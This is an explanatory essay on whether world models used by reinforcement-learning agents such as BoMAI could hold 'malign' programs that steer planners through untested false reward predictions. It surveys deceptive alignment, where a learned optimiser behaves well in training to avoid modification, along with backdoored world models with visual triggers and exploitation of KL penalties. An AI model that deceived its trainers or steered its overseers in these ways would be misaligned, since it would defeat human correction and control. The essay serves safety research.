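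A short calculation supports the warning. If the shortest program for the true world model has K bits, the universal machine gives any history at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true model gives it. So if the machine's prior is more than 2ᴷ times the true model's, its posterior probability stays higher than the true model's however much data arrives. The prior that Cohen adopted in May 2019 favoured machines with few states, which is close to what he had warned against. The post's summary of the changes does not explain how the new version avoids the problem.

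### What the inhabitants would have to know

Even if the program is short enough, its inhabitants need to know how their world determines the machine's output. A Turing machine writes to its output tape but never reads from it, so nothing in the simulated world depends on what the tape contains. The inhabitants could discover every law of their physics and still not know which events the machine outputs, or whether it writes a live cell as 1 or 0.

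Even a tiny machine has many possible output rules. A machine with 5 states that reads one binary symbol from each of three tapes can be in 5 × 8 = 40 situations. If it can output a 0, a 1 or nothing in each of them, there are 3⁴⁰ possible output rules, or about 63 bits of uncertainty.

In the 2019 discussion, Cohen assumed for the sake of argument that the output channel had some recognisable effect in the simulated world. Xu's argument doesn't need that assumption, because the inhabitants can estimate which output rules are simplest and send the same message through many of them, without having to succeed under every rule. The honest program also has to specify an output rule that picks out a particular camera or keyboard. Nobody designed the camera to be easy to read from the laws of physics, whereas the inhabitants can deliberately put their message in places that simple rules pick out.

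This reply only partly meets the objection. The bits the inhabitants lose by guessing belong in W, and Xu's 2 bytes for the output rule may be far too few. The inhabitants of one of BoMAI's models are in a slightly better position, because the machine reads the agent's actions and those actions can affect their world. They might at least notice that something is sending them messages.

The inhabitants must also understand the user well enough to exercise control. *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, a 2024 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, questions whether they could. Someone who uses the universal prior needs far more computing power than any single program inside it has, so the argument requires that understanding the user take far less computing power than using the prior. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve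 the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

The inhabitants' task is easier because BoMAI relies on one model. If their program is BoMAI's MAP model, the agent's plan depends on their reward reports alone. To steer a mixture, they would have to estimate what all the other programs predict. They still need to simulate the operator, but an honest model must do that too.

The inhabitants would also need to know which universal machine was chosen. Xu's estimate of 20 to 30 bits for this part of S assumes that they can recognise users whose version of the prior favours them. Xu suggests preventing this by using very precise historical data to choose the machine. The inhabitants would then have to simulate the user's history in the same detail to identify the machine. This would remove most of those 20 to 30 bits from the count above but leave the savings from ignoring empty space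 and unimportant decisions.

Defenders of the universal prior often say that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, because different versions converge as data accumulate, and that the prior's uncomputability is tolerable because computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these two defences are in tension. Even without that dilemma, convergence would offer little reassurance about the malign model, because convergence concerns only predictions of the data that actually arrive. Two versions of the prior can agree perfectly about C while disagreeing about A forever. If a change of machine adds 10 bits to the malign program and it was only 5 bits ahead of the honest one, their order reverses permanently.

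Different civilisations may not cancel each other out, even though they have no reason to all prefer the same outcome. Xu argues that weight falls exponentially with length, so a single simple world may hold most of the influence over any given decision. Several worlds could also take turns at random. If each of 100 worlds acts with a probability of 1 per cent, each loses about 7 bits by acting. With BoMAI they would not need to take turns, because only the civilisation in the MAP model has any influence.

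### Predictions without feedback

Given enough data, the universal prior is guaranteed to predict as well as the best program in any computable world. A second reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that malign programs therefore cannot keep any influence in the long run, because each false prediction reduces their weight. But the reviewer added that the guarantee fails if the world's behaviour depends on the predictor's output. This exception applies to a reinforcement learner, because its data always depend on its actions, which depend on its predictions.

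A commenter replied that malign programs need only important decisions on which the user gets no feedback and the ability to recognise those decisions. BoMAI's planner provides both whenever it considers an action that nobody takes. But the commenter thought the problem unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a learner that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computing power poorly, which designers have other reasons to avoid. Kosoy disagreed with this as well. She thought the learner could work out in general terms what the attackers would do without having to simulate them.

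Opinion on the argument remains divided. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025, with titles ranging from "Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign" to "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." In the latest, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than he used to. He points out that the universal prior treats the predictor as if it were outside the world, although any real predictor runs on a computer inside it. He thinks this mistake might give malign programs an opportunity, but he still has many reservations.

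The comments on Wyeth's post contain a version of the 2019 attack. One participant pointed out that a predictor's total error is still bounded when its running time is limited. Another replied that a program with goals can stay well within that bound by choosing carefully when to be wrong, or by making false predictions only about actions that the agent is unlikely to choose. The second participant might have paid $400 for a post explaining why the bound rules this out.

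A third participant suggested that a sensible agent could refuse to cooperate with such programs, as one might refuse to give in to blackmail. But the agent sees no blackmailer. Its world model starts to predict that most available actions will have terrible results, and the agent needs that model to make any decision. Another comment noted that such threats can stay credible longer than promises, because an agent that gives in to a threat never tests it.

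## Whether trained predictors acquire goals of their own

The malign program is one entry on a list of all possible programs, and nobody can search that list. Engineers who want a world model usually train a neural network instead. A network has a fixed structure and many adjustable numbers called weights. The engineers start with random weights, then repeatedly compare the network's predictions with recorded outcomes and use *gradient descent* to change each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes a recent example, a model that learns from the results of past machine-learning programs to predict how well a new one will score before anyone runs it.

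### What changes when a network replaces the list

Training tests the same predictions as Bayes' rule does. A common measure of error is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the recorded outcomes. This sum is minus the logarithm of the product in BoMAI's posterior, so the predictions for A and B affect neither the error nor the posterior.

Training does influence the predictions for A and B, though. The same weights compute every prediction, so a correction for M1 also changes the prediction for A. By contrast, each program on BoMAI's list has fixed predictions, and the data change only its posterior. A network's prediction for A depends on how the network generalises from the actions in the data, which often works well but is not guaranteed to.

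Gradient descent also searches far more narrowly, examining only the networks along one path from a random starting point. These networks usually all do the same amount of arithmetic for each prediction. A network with a billion weights does roughly 2 billion operations per prediction. Christiano estimated that accurately simulating one BoMAI episode would take at least 10¹⁵ steps, about 500,000 times as many. Such a network does too little computation to simulate a world in which life evolves, so any goals it had would have to come from training.

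### How training could produce a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that training could give a predictor goals of its own. It calls a system an *optimiser* if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything.

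Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that give a low error. If the network it finds also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*. The engineers choose the error measure, but they do not directly choose the objective of the network's own search. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to red things, in which case it will ignore a blue door and head for a red object instead.

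Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when training would favour a network that searches. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, and each needs its own solution. Training can supply P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend f(x) of these bits on building a search procedure that supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up, and divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

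(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 10 of them to build. With 5 kinds of situation, each gets 200 bits if the network does no search, and every bit of search lowers that total by 1. With 20 kinds, each gets only 50 bits if the network does no search, but 100 if training uses all of P to build search. More varied tasks therefore favour mesa-optimisers.

Search can also make a network simpler, because a general method for solving mazes takes fewer bits to write down than directions through one long maze. This is close to Wei Dai's point about the stranded robot, and Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect a penalty on length to favour optimisers and a penalty on computation time to disfavour them. They add a condition with no counterpart on BoMAI's list, which is that gradient descent can find an optimiser only if the partly built versions along the way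 already reduce the error, since it moves in small steps.

These arguments apply most directly to a network whose outputs are actions. A world model outputs predictions, and a separate planner does the searching, so there is less need for search inside the network. But a world model may have to predict people. BoMAI's rewards come from an operator who has goals and thinks about how to reach them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reason about such a person could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimisation.

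They also consider the arrangement at issue here, in which engineers train a network to predict reward and combine it with a hand-written planner. They think this avoids some of the problem, because training penalises a bad prediction even if it would have led to a good action. However, they warn that training does not fully determine what the network predicts in situations outside the training data.

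A mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective might perform well in training only to avoid having its objective changed. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. In their example, training rewards an agent for going to corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after the first or second. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can go to B in the remaining three.

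Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this behaviour. The agent's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, the agent must know what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A world model could meet the last condition before training finishes, because nobody ever tests its low report about A. The first condition looks much harder to meet. Hubinger and colleagues think such objectives are most plausible when a task requires planning across episodes, and predicting the next reward doesn't require that.

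*Inner alignment* is the problem of making a network's own objective match the one its engineers trained it on. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano considered whether, if this problem turns out to be hard for networks that choose actions, it would be much easier for networks that predict. He would bet against it being much easier at 1:1 odds but not at 1:2, which puts his probability that it would be between a third and a half.

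Cohen replied that a network trained to imitate someone's actions is also a predictor, so hidden optimisers should be about equally likely in both cases. He wasn't sure of this and suspected he had misunderstood the question. He also thought that practical approximations to BoMAI might create new opportunities for such optimisers, for instance if the planner sampled possible futures instead of checking every policy. He left that for later research.

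### Cohen and Hutter on imitation

Cohen later returned to imitation with Hutter, his co-author on BoMAI, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A network that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, while training pushes it towards a good one. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs an unusually careful argument, and they criticise six arguments that they think fall short.

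Cohen and Hutter's opening argument is less reassuring about world models than about imitators. A world model that reports a reward of 0 for action A, when the operator would have typed 0.9, imitates the operator very badly, but nobody compares the two numbers while the agent avoids A. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators, and they regard capable agents that plan over the long term as a serious extinction risk.

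Cohen and Hutter's reply to the deceptive-alignment argument has more bearing on world models. Part of it concerns what a goal-directed subroutine would believe. Such a subroutine emerges in an imitator only if it helps with prediction, which requires it to understand how its choices affect a computation that ends when the network outputs its answer. It does not have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training will change its weights, or that its later outputs will affect the world. It may know a great deal about the Earth, but it would need additional machinery to connect its own choices to events there. They argue that a subroutine with the simpler beliefs would predict just as well, so training does little to favor the more complex ones.

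This argument is strong when engineers train a network on a fixed set of recordings, because the network's outputs never affect the data. It is somewhat weaker for an agent like BoMAI that keeps learning from its own episodes, because its data contain some evidence that the model's outputs affect the world. But representing this connection might not improve the model's predictions much, because the model receives each action as an input and doesn't have to predict it.

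The other part of the reply concerns the weights. A deceptive imitator would need some machinery that works out what a human would do, and a goal-directed part that lets this answer through during training. Cohen and Hutter point out that always letting the answer through takes no computation, so training would reduce the error further by using the goal-directed part's weights for something else. That part could not prevent this by behaving well, because its only real choice is whether to let the imitation through, which gives it almost no control over how training changes its weights.

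A malign world model also outputs the true reward whenever someone will check it, so the same pressure would act on it. How quickly the pressure works is less clear. If some weights have no effect on any tested prediction, gradient descent on the prediction error leaves them unchanged. Engineers often add a small penalty that shrinks all weights, which would eventually remove these idle ones. If each step shrinks a weight by 0.01 per cent, an idle weight falls to about 0.005 per cent of its original size after 100,000 steps. But a weight that also helps with prediction would not shrink away.

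Cohen and Hutter compare a network with such shared weights to one that has learned to identify both pictures and music and then continues training on pictures alone. Its ability to identify music will degrade as the weights specialise. They expect goals to degrade in the same way, although they say that this is "not a knockdown argument" and that it depends on the network's architecture.

Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that a network able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which would then find that controlling humans serves its ends. They reply that a planning subroutine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects. When a network simulates the operator's planning, it supplies the operator's goal and actions, and it uses the resulting plan as part of a prediction without carrying it out. This seems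 right, and it also weakens the suggestion that modelling people gives a network goals, because a world model can predict what the operator wants without having its own ranking of A, B and C.

### Simplicity and counting

Hubinger and colleagues also make a counting argument. Many objectives match the intended one on the training data, but few match it everywhere. Because there are so many wrong objectives, some are probably simpler than the intended one, and training favours simple networks.

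The seven-action example allows a similar count. Suppose predicted rewards come in steps of 0.05, giving 21 possible values, and the data determine only the predictions for M1, M2 and M3. There are then 21⁴, or 194,481, ways to fill in the predictions for A, B, C and D, and only one is right about all four. In 2,197 of them, the prediction for C is the correct 0.65 and the other three are lower, so the agent takes C and nothing contradicts the model.

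If training chose evenly among these possibilities, the chance of getting all four right would be one in 194,481. Trained networks often generalise far better than that, which is a standard objection to counting arguments. Gradient descent does not choose evenly among everything that fits the data, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves cite evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions. The count also isn't evidence that a network has goals, because an honest network that extrapolates badly could produce any of the 2,197 sets of predictions that lead the agent to C.

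It therefore matters whether the simple networks are the ones with goals. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn to act optimally instead of as a human would. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all its data. They argue that a model that expects human behaviour in most contexts and optimal behaviour in a few would be needlessly complex, and that no human has ever planned so thoroughly as to take over the world just to be sure of succeeding.

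Part of that answer relies on data that distinguish human from optimal behaviour, and no comparable data exist for the rewards of untried actions. But the point about cumbersome models still applies. A network that gives true rewards for some actions and 0 for the rest needs the rule for true rewards, a test for when to use it, and a ranking of consequences, and it would have to save at least as much elsewhere. One of BoMAI's programs might save time or memory by rejecting actions early. A typical network does the same arithmetic for every action, so rejecting some early would save no time, though it might free some weights for other uses. Simplicity seems to favour the network that gives true rewards for every action, but neither side has measured this.

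### Planners and ordinary errors

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a world model, which describes what would happen, from a planner, which chooses what to do. The distinction helps in sorting the evidence, because confusing the two makes it hard to tell where a failure came from. A planner can fail badly even when its world model has no goals, because the plan with the highest predicted reward is often one that the model overrates. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

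*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite of their real-world order. The paper is theoretical, with a three-state example. It proves that if the available policies include every small adjustment of some policy's action probabilities, the only unexploitable models are those that rank all the policies exactly in their real-world order, apart from trivial cases in which every policy has the same value. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid this problem.

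Many of these reversals could be too small to matter, so the paper also derives a safe planning horizon. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what follows any action in any state, and let ε be the largest reversal in total reward that the designer will tolerate. No reversal exceeds ε if the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

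H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and an error of 1 per cent, H is 11 steps. To plan about ten times as far ahead (101 steps) with the same tolerance, the designer must cut the error a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent.

This guarantee doesn't protect against a malign model, because δ covers every action, including those that nobody has tried. The data cannot establish that δ is small. A model that is perfect about all tested actions could still have δ = 1, and H is then only 1 + ε. (The paper assumes that the planner knows the reward function and errs only about what happens next, so applying it here means treating the operator's typed number as part of what happens next.)

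In the seven-action example, A ranks above C in the world but below C in the malign model, so the model is exploitable by this definition. An honest model that underrates A is exploitable too. The theorem is about what a planner does with a model's errors, whatever their cause.

*One Life to Learn* (2025) checked a learned world model's rankings directly. The researchers wrote two plans for each of three scenarios and ran both in the model and in the real environment. The model identified the better plan all three times. This is evidence of ordinary accuracy, but a planner would compare far more than two plans and would seek out those the model overrates.

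### An agent that exploits a predictor's uncertainty

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent and the purely predictive model it started as, to limit how far the agent moves from that model. The predictor learned from human text, so an agent that stays close to it should avoid doing things no human would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how this penalty can fail.

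Their proof uses a universal prior and pairs each program that predicts the trusted humans with a twin. The twin makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts whatever actions would earn the agent a nearly maximal reward. It needs extra code to describe the event, the reward and the switch. If that code takes 30 bits, the twins hold at least about a billionth of the weight of the originals, and no amount of data from before the event can reduce that share. An agent that follows the twins' predictions after the event incurs a KL divergence of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits).

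Like the malign model, the twins match an honest model on all the data so far. But each twin is longer than its original, so under this prior it would not become the MAP model. The twins matter here only because the agent seeks out behaviour to which the predictor assigns a very low but nonzero probability.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another network scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received that score as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation.

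With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The first few used much of the budget, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it shifted less fully towards silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original predictor to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of cases and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent.

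A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even that small a share of real conversations. If they are right, the predictor overestimated the probability of silence, which is an ordinary error, and the agent exploited it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Mixtral had an aim. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not verify the theory's claim that high-reward policies are simple because they are nearly optimal.

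### A world model that makes other actions look bad

The closest experiment to the 2019 construction comes from computer security. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied the risk of downloading a trained world model from an untrustworthy source. They modified models so that a visual trigger, such as a red patch in the camera image, would make a planner choose a particular action, without changing the user's goals, data or planning code.

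When the trigger appears, the modified model's predictions change so that the attacker's chosen action looks best. The planner, not the model, then selects that action by its normal procedure. In one version, the model predicts that every other action leads to an inescapable bad state, much like reporting 0 for A and B. Without this part of the modification, the agent still failed at its task when the trigger appeared, but it no longer took the attacker's chosen action.

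The numbers are a planner's success rates on four simulated tasks: reaching with an arm, moving between rooms, pushing an object and handling a cube.

| Task | Original model | Modified model, no trigger | Modified model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 81.0% | 78.0% | 10.7% |
| TwoRoom | 88.0% | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| PushT | 90.0% | 82.0% | 1.3% |
| Cube | 72.0% | 66.7% | 24.7% |

In another set of experiments, the user trained a new controller entirely on futures generated by the world model. A simulated walking robot scored an average of 961 without the trigger and 42 with it. With an unmodified world model, the score stayed at 940 when the trigger was present. When the user trained the robot to run instead of walk, only four of its six joints followed the attacker's chosen action, but the trigger still reduced the score from 445 to 40.

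Ordinary tests did not reliably distinguish the modified models from clean ones. Moderate retraining on clean data preserved normal performance but could leave the triggered failure intact. More aggressive retraining could remove the failure, but only after substantially harming normal performance. This supports the claim that more data of the same kind may not correct a model's behaviour on other kinds of input.

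In these experiments, the attacker deliberately trained their own aim into the model. The results therefore show that a real network can steer a planner in roughly the way the 2019 comment describes, but they are not evidence that a network would learn to do so from prediction alone. The modified models are also easier to detect than the malign model, because they steer the agent to an action that fails, and the outcome contradicts their predictions. The malign model predicts C's reward correctly.

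*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes a simpler manipulation, whose aim also comes from a person. For each action, the model predicts the effects of a different one. If it swaps the effects of "stop" and "speed up", even a perfect planner will choose the wrong action.

There appears to be no published case of a world model trained only to predict learning to misreport rewards strategically, and no direct test for it. A test would need to distinguish errors that serve a goal from ordinary ones. Researchers could train two networks on tasks with the same rewards, but swap the consequences that two untried actions have outside the task. Each network would need enough information to predict those consequences. If the errors in predicted reward moved with the consequences from one action to the other, this would suggest a preference between the consequences. If the errors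 stayed with the same actions, they would probably be ordinary mistakes. A negative result from a small network would be weak evidence about a more capable one, because such steering takes a great deal of foresight.

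## Planning rules that rely less on one model

BoMAI follows whichever model ranks first, whether that model has goals or only makes mistakes. A designer who can't tell the two apart could choose a planning rule that gives any single model less influence. The agent could average its models' predictions, act on the most pessimistic prediction, act on the most optimistic one, or ask a person for help when the models disagree.

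To compare these rules, suppose the agent in the seven-action example has only two models left, the truthful one and the malign one that favours C. None of the papers discussed below covers this case, so the calculations for it are new. The table gives the reward each rule predicts for each action if the models are equally probable.

| Action | Truthful model | Malign model | Average | Worst case | Best case |
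|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| M2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 |

### Averaging the models

If the truthful model has posterior weight w, the Bayes mixture predicts 0.9w for A and 0.65 for C. The agent therefore takes A only if w is more than 0.65/0.9, or about 72 per cent.

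Taking C never changes the weights, because both models predict its reward correctly. An agent that starts with w at 70 per cent therefore takes C in every episode. One that starts at 75 per cent takes A, receives 0.9, and never uses the malign model again.

BoMAI would do better than the mixture when w is between 50 and 72 per cent. Its MAP model is the truthful one once w exceeds 50 per cent, so it takes A while the mixture still takes C. The truthful model needs even more weight to correct the mixture if the action the malign model favours is nearly as good as the best one. If the malign model favoured B, the truthful model would need 89 per cent. The mixture does better than BoMAI when the leading model has only a small share of the posterior and the other models do not support its false reports.

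An agent that plans further ahead might take A just to find out which model is right. Suppose it has N episodes left and can return to C if A disappoints. Trying A once and then settling on the better action beats taking C throughout if

w > 0.65 ÷ (0.25N + 0.65)

With 100 episodes left, a truthful model with 2.5 per cent of the weight is enough. BoMAI can't plan this way, because it doesn't count rewards after the current episode.

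A malign model could discourage the experiment by also predicting that A leads to a reward of 0 in every later episode. Trying A is then worth 0.9wN and taking C is worth 0.65N, so the threshold returns to 72 per cent however many episodes remain.

### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a threat of this kind can make a mixture planner stick to almost any behaviour. The theorem concerns AIXI, which plans with a mixture over every computable world. For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ (the average of all the models, weighted by some universal prior), and any small positive number ε, Leike and Hutter build a new prior.

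1. They define a world model ν that makes the same predictions as ξ while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever.
2. They combine the two as ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. This is still a universal mixture, since every computable world keeps some weight.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything that happens. Their shares of the posterior therefore stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).
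4. Values lie between 0 and 1, and only ξ's share can promise any reward after a departure. Departing is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

If π's expected reward under ξ is more than ε, following π is the only optimal choice. With ε = 0.01, the threatening model has about 99 per cent of the weight and departing from π is worth at most 0.0099, so the agent departs only if it expects almost no reward from following π. Leike and Hutter call such a prior *dogmatic*, because fear of "hell" makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

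The policy π could even be "always take D", which earns 0.3. The malign model in the seven-action example can't make the agent follow this policy, because the mentor's actions would expose its false reports. AIXI has no mentor, so nobody takes M3 and shows that departing from D can earn 0.6.

When a universal prior is used only to predict a computable sequence, changing the reference computer changes the bound on the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI, which also acts, has no comparable guarantee, because its choices determine which errors it can discover. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to lists of models that do not include the mixture itself. It uses a prior that gives each world much less weight than a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows policy π and punishes every departure from it.

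The theorem shows that a full mixture isn't safe under every prior. It doesn't show that an ordinary prior is dogmatic, because Leike and Hutter give the threatening model nearly all the weight by construction. If each extra bit halves a program's prior and a threatening program is 10 bits longer than the truthful one, it has about a thousandth of the truthful one's weight, but it would need about 28 per cent of the total to keep the agent away from A.

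### Assuming the worst

A cautious planner could score each action by the lowest reward that any plausible model predicts for it, then take the action with the highest score. In the table, A and B score 0 and C scores 0.65, so the agent takes C. The malign model's false reports count in full, even if that model is much less probable than the truthful one.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent that adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined posterior exceeds a chosen fraction β. It then selects the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. If β is close to 0, the agent plans with only the MAP model, as BoMAI does.

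This kind of caution makes the agent easier to steer. With β at 95 per cent, the malign model enters the set once it has 5 per cent of the weight, and the agent then takes C. It would need about 28 per cent to steer an agent that plans with the mixture, and 50 per cent to steer BoMAI.

Planning for the worst case does protect the agent against overstated rewards. If the malign model reported 1 for D while the truthful model reported 0.3, the worst case would be 0.3, and the agent would not take D. The same reasoning helps with the memory-reading model. A trick that earns a high reward only if the reward comes from a memory cell has a poor worst case when the planner also considers a model in which the operator decides the reward. Cohen and Hutter make this argument informally and do not claim to have settled it.

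The agent can also hand control to a mentor. At each timestep, it draws one world model and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

In the seven-action example, this does not expose the malign model. The agent expects 0.65 from C, while the mentor averages 0.5, so an agent that knows the mentor's policy has no reason to defer. Even if it did defer, the mentor would take M1, M2 or M3, which both models predict correctly.

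Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to 0. They also prove a safety result about any event E that has never happened and is simple enough to recognise. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c · w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. Here w(μ) is the true model's prior, and c is the prior of a certain twin divided by w(μ). The twin matches the true model until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no data can separate the two. If β is high enough to keep the twin in the set, the worst-case value of causing E is 0.

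The safety proof thus uses the same device as the dogmatic prior, an untested prediction of zero reward. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would therefore escape the steering. Let E be the event that somebody takes C. If the set includes the twin that predicts zero reward for the agent after E, C's worst-case value is 0 too, and the agent settles for M3 and its reward of 0.6.

This could require extreme pessimism. If the true model's prior and c are both one in a thousand, β must be 99.999999 per cent to reduce the chance of failure to 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model starts with more weight.

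The agent then gives up every action that the mentor would never take, including A. It can still beat the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, and the agent learns to choose the reward of 1 more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect a very pessimistic agent to do modestly better than a human mentor, because people often miss patterns in what they observe.

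In *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, an agent also plans for the worst case, but only where it has no good basis for assigning probabilities. It handles the rest of its uncertainty by ordinary averaging. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working version.

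In one test, the agent chose between two arms that paid 1 with unknown and changing probabilities. The first arm's probability lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulled the second, which guaranteed an average payoff of at least 0.4. It also chose optimally in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of a box depend on a prediction of the agent's choice.

The most relevant test is a "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the arm that gives rewards more often occasionally subtracts 1,000. Regret in the table is the median expected loss compared with a player who knows the world.

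| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent that was badly wrong about the risk. When nearly every world was safe, it did about a hundred times worse than the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, and the infra-Bayesian agent's total regret equals 99 such pulls. It avoided the better arm because it could not rule out a trap. A malign model could exploit this caution by predicting a trap that does not exist, but Aryal and colleagues did not test that. Their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only decisions that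 do not change its later situation.

### Assuming the best

The opposite rule gives each action the highest reward that any plausible model predicts. In the table, A then has a value of 0.9, so the agent takes it. The reward contradicts the malign model, and the steering ends after one episode. This works however little weight the truthful model had, as long as the agent still considers it.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, develop agents that plan optimistically. Cohen and Hutter based their pessimistic agent on these, replacing the maximum over models with a minimum. An optimistic agent tests whether an option is as good as it might be, but doesn't investigate how bad a poor option is. If one option will return between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the optimistic agent ignores the first, while an explorer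 that always chose the most uncertain option would try it.

When the agent has a finite list of deterministic models that includes the true one, Sunehag and Hutter bound its errors by a number proportional to the length of the list. Roughly, the agent eliminates a model each time the results fall short of what that model predicted. For worlds built from separate laws, each of which predicts only part of what happens, they give a better bound that grows with the number of laws. For example, twenty independent questions with two possible answers each give about a million worlds but only 40 laws.

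Optimism makes the opposite kind of false report, one that overstates a reward, more effective. If a model reports 1 for D, the optimistic agent chooses D immediately, whereas under BoMAI's rule the model would first have to become the most probable. The agent receives 0.3 and discards the model, but another model can then report 1 for D in the next episode, as in the earlier example with 999 false models.

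If D does permanent damage, even one episode is too many. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that their bounds do not prevent this, since an agent that destroys itself makes no further errors. They suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that at least one model predicts will be disastrous, then choose optimistically among the rest. The malign model could defeat that rule by predicting disaster for A and B, which would leave C as the best remaining action.

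### The price of trying everything

Other kinds of exploration expose the malign model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends *Thompson sampling* as a remedy for dogmatic priors. The agent draws one model at random, with probability equal to the model's posterior weight, and follows it for a while before drawing again. If the truthful model has 1 per cent of the weight, the agent takes A after about 100 draws on average. But the agent follows a malign model completely whenever it draws one.

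Random exploration is simpler but works well only when there are few possible actions. An agent that picks one of the seven actions at random in 1 per cent of episodes will try A and D about once each in 700 episodes. If its actions are texts of 100 characters, it will almost certainly never find the best one.

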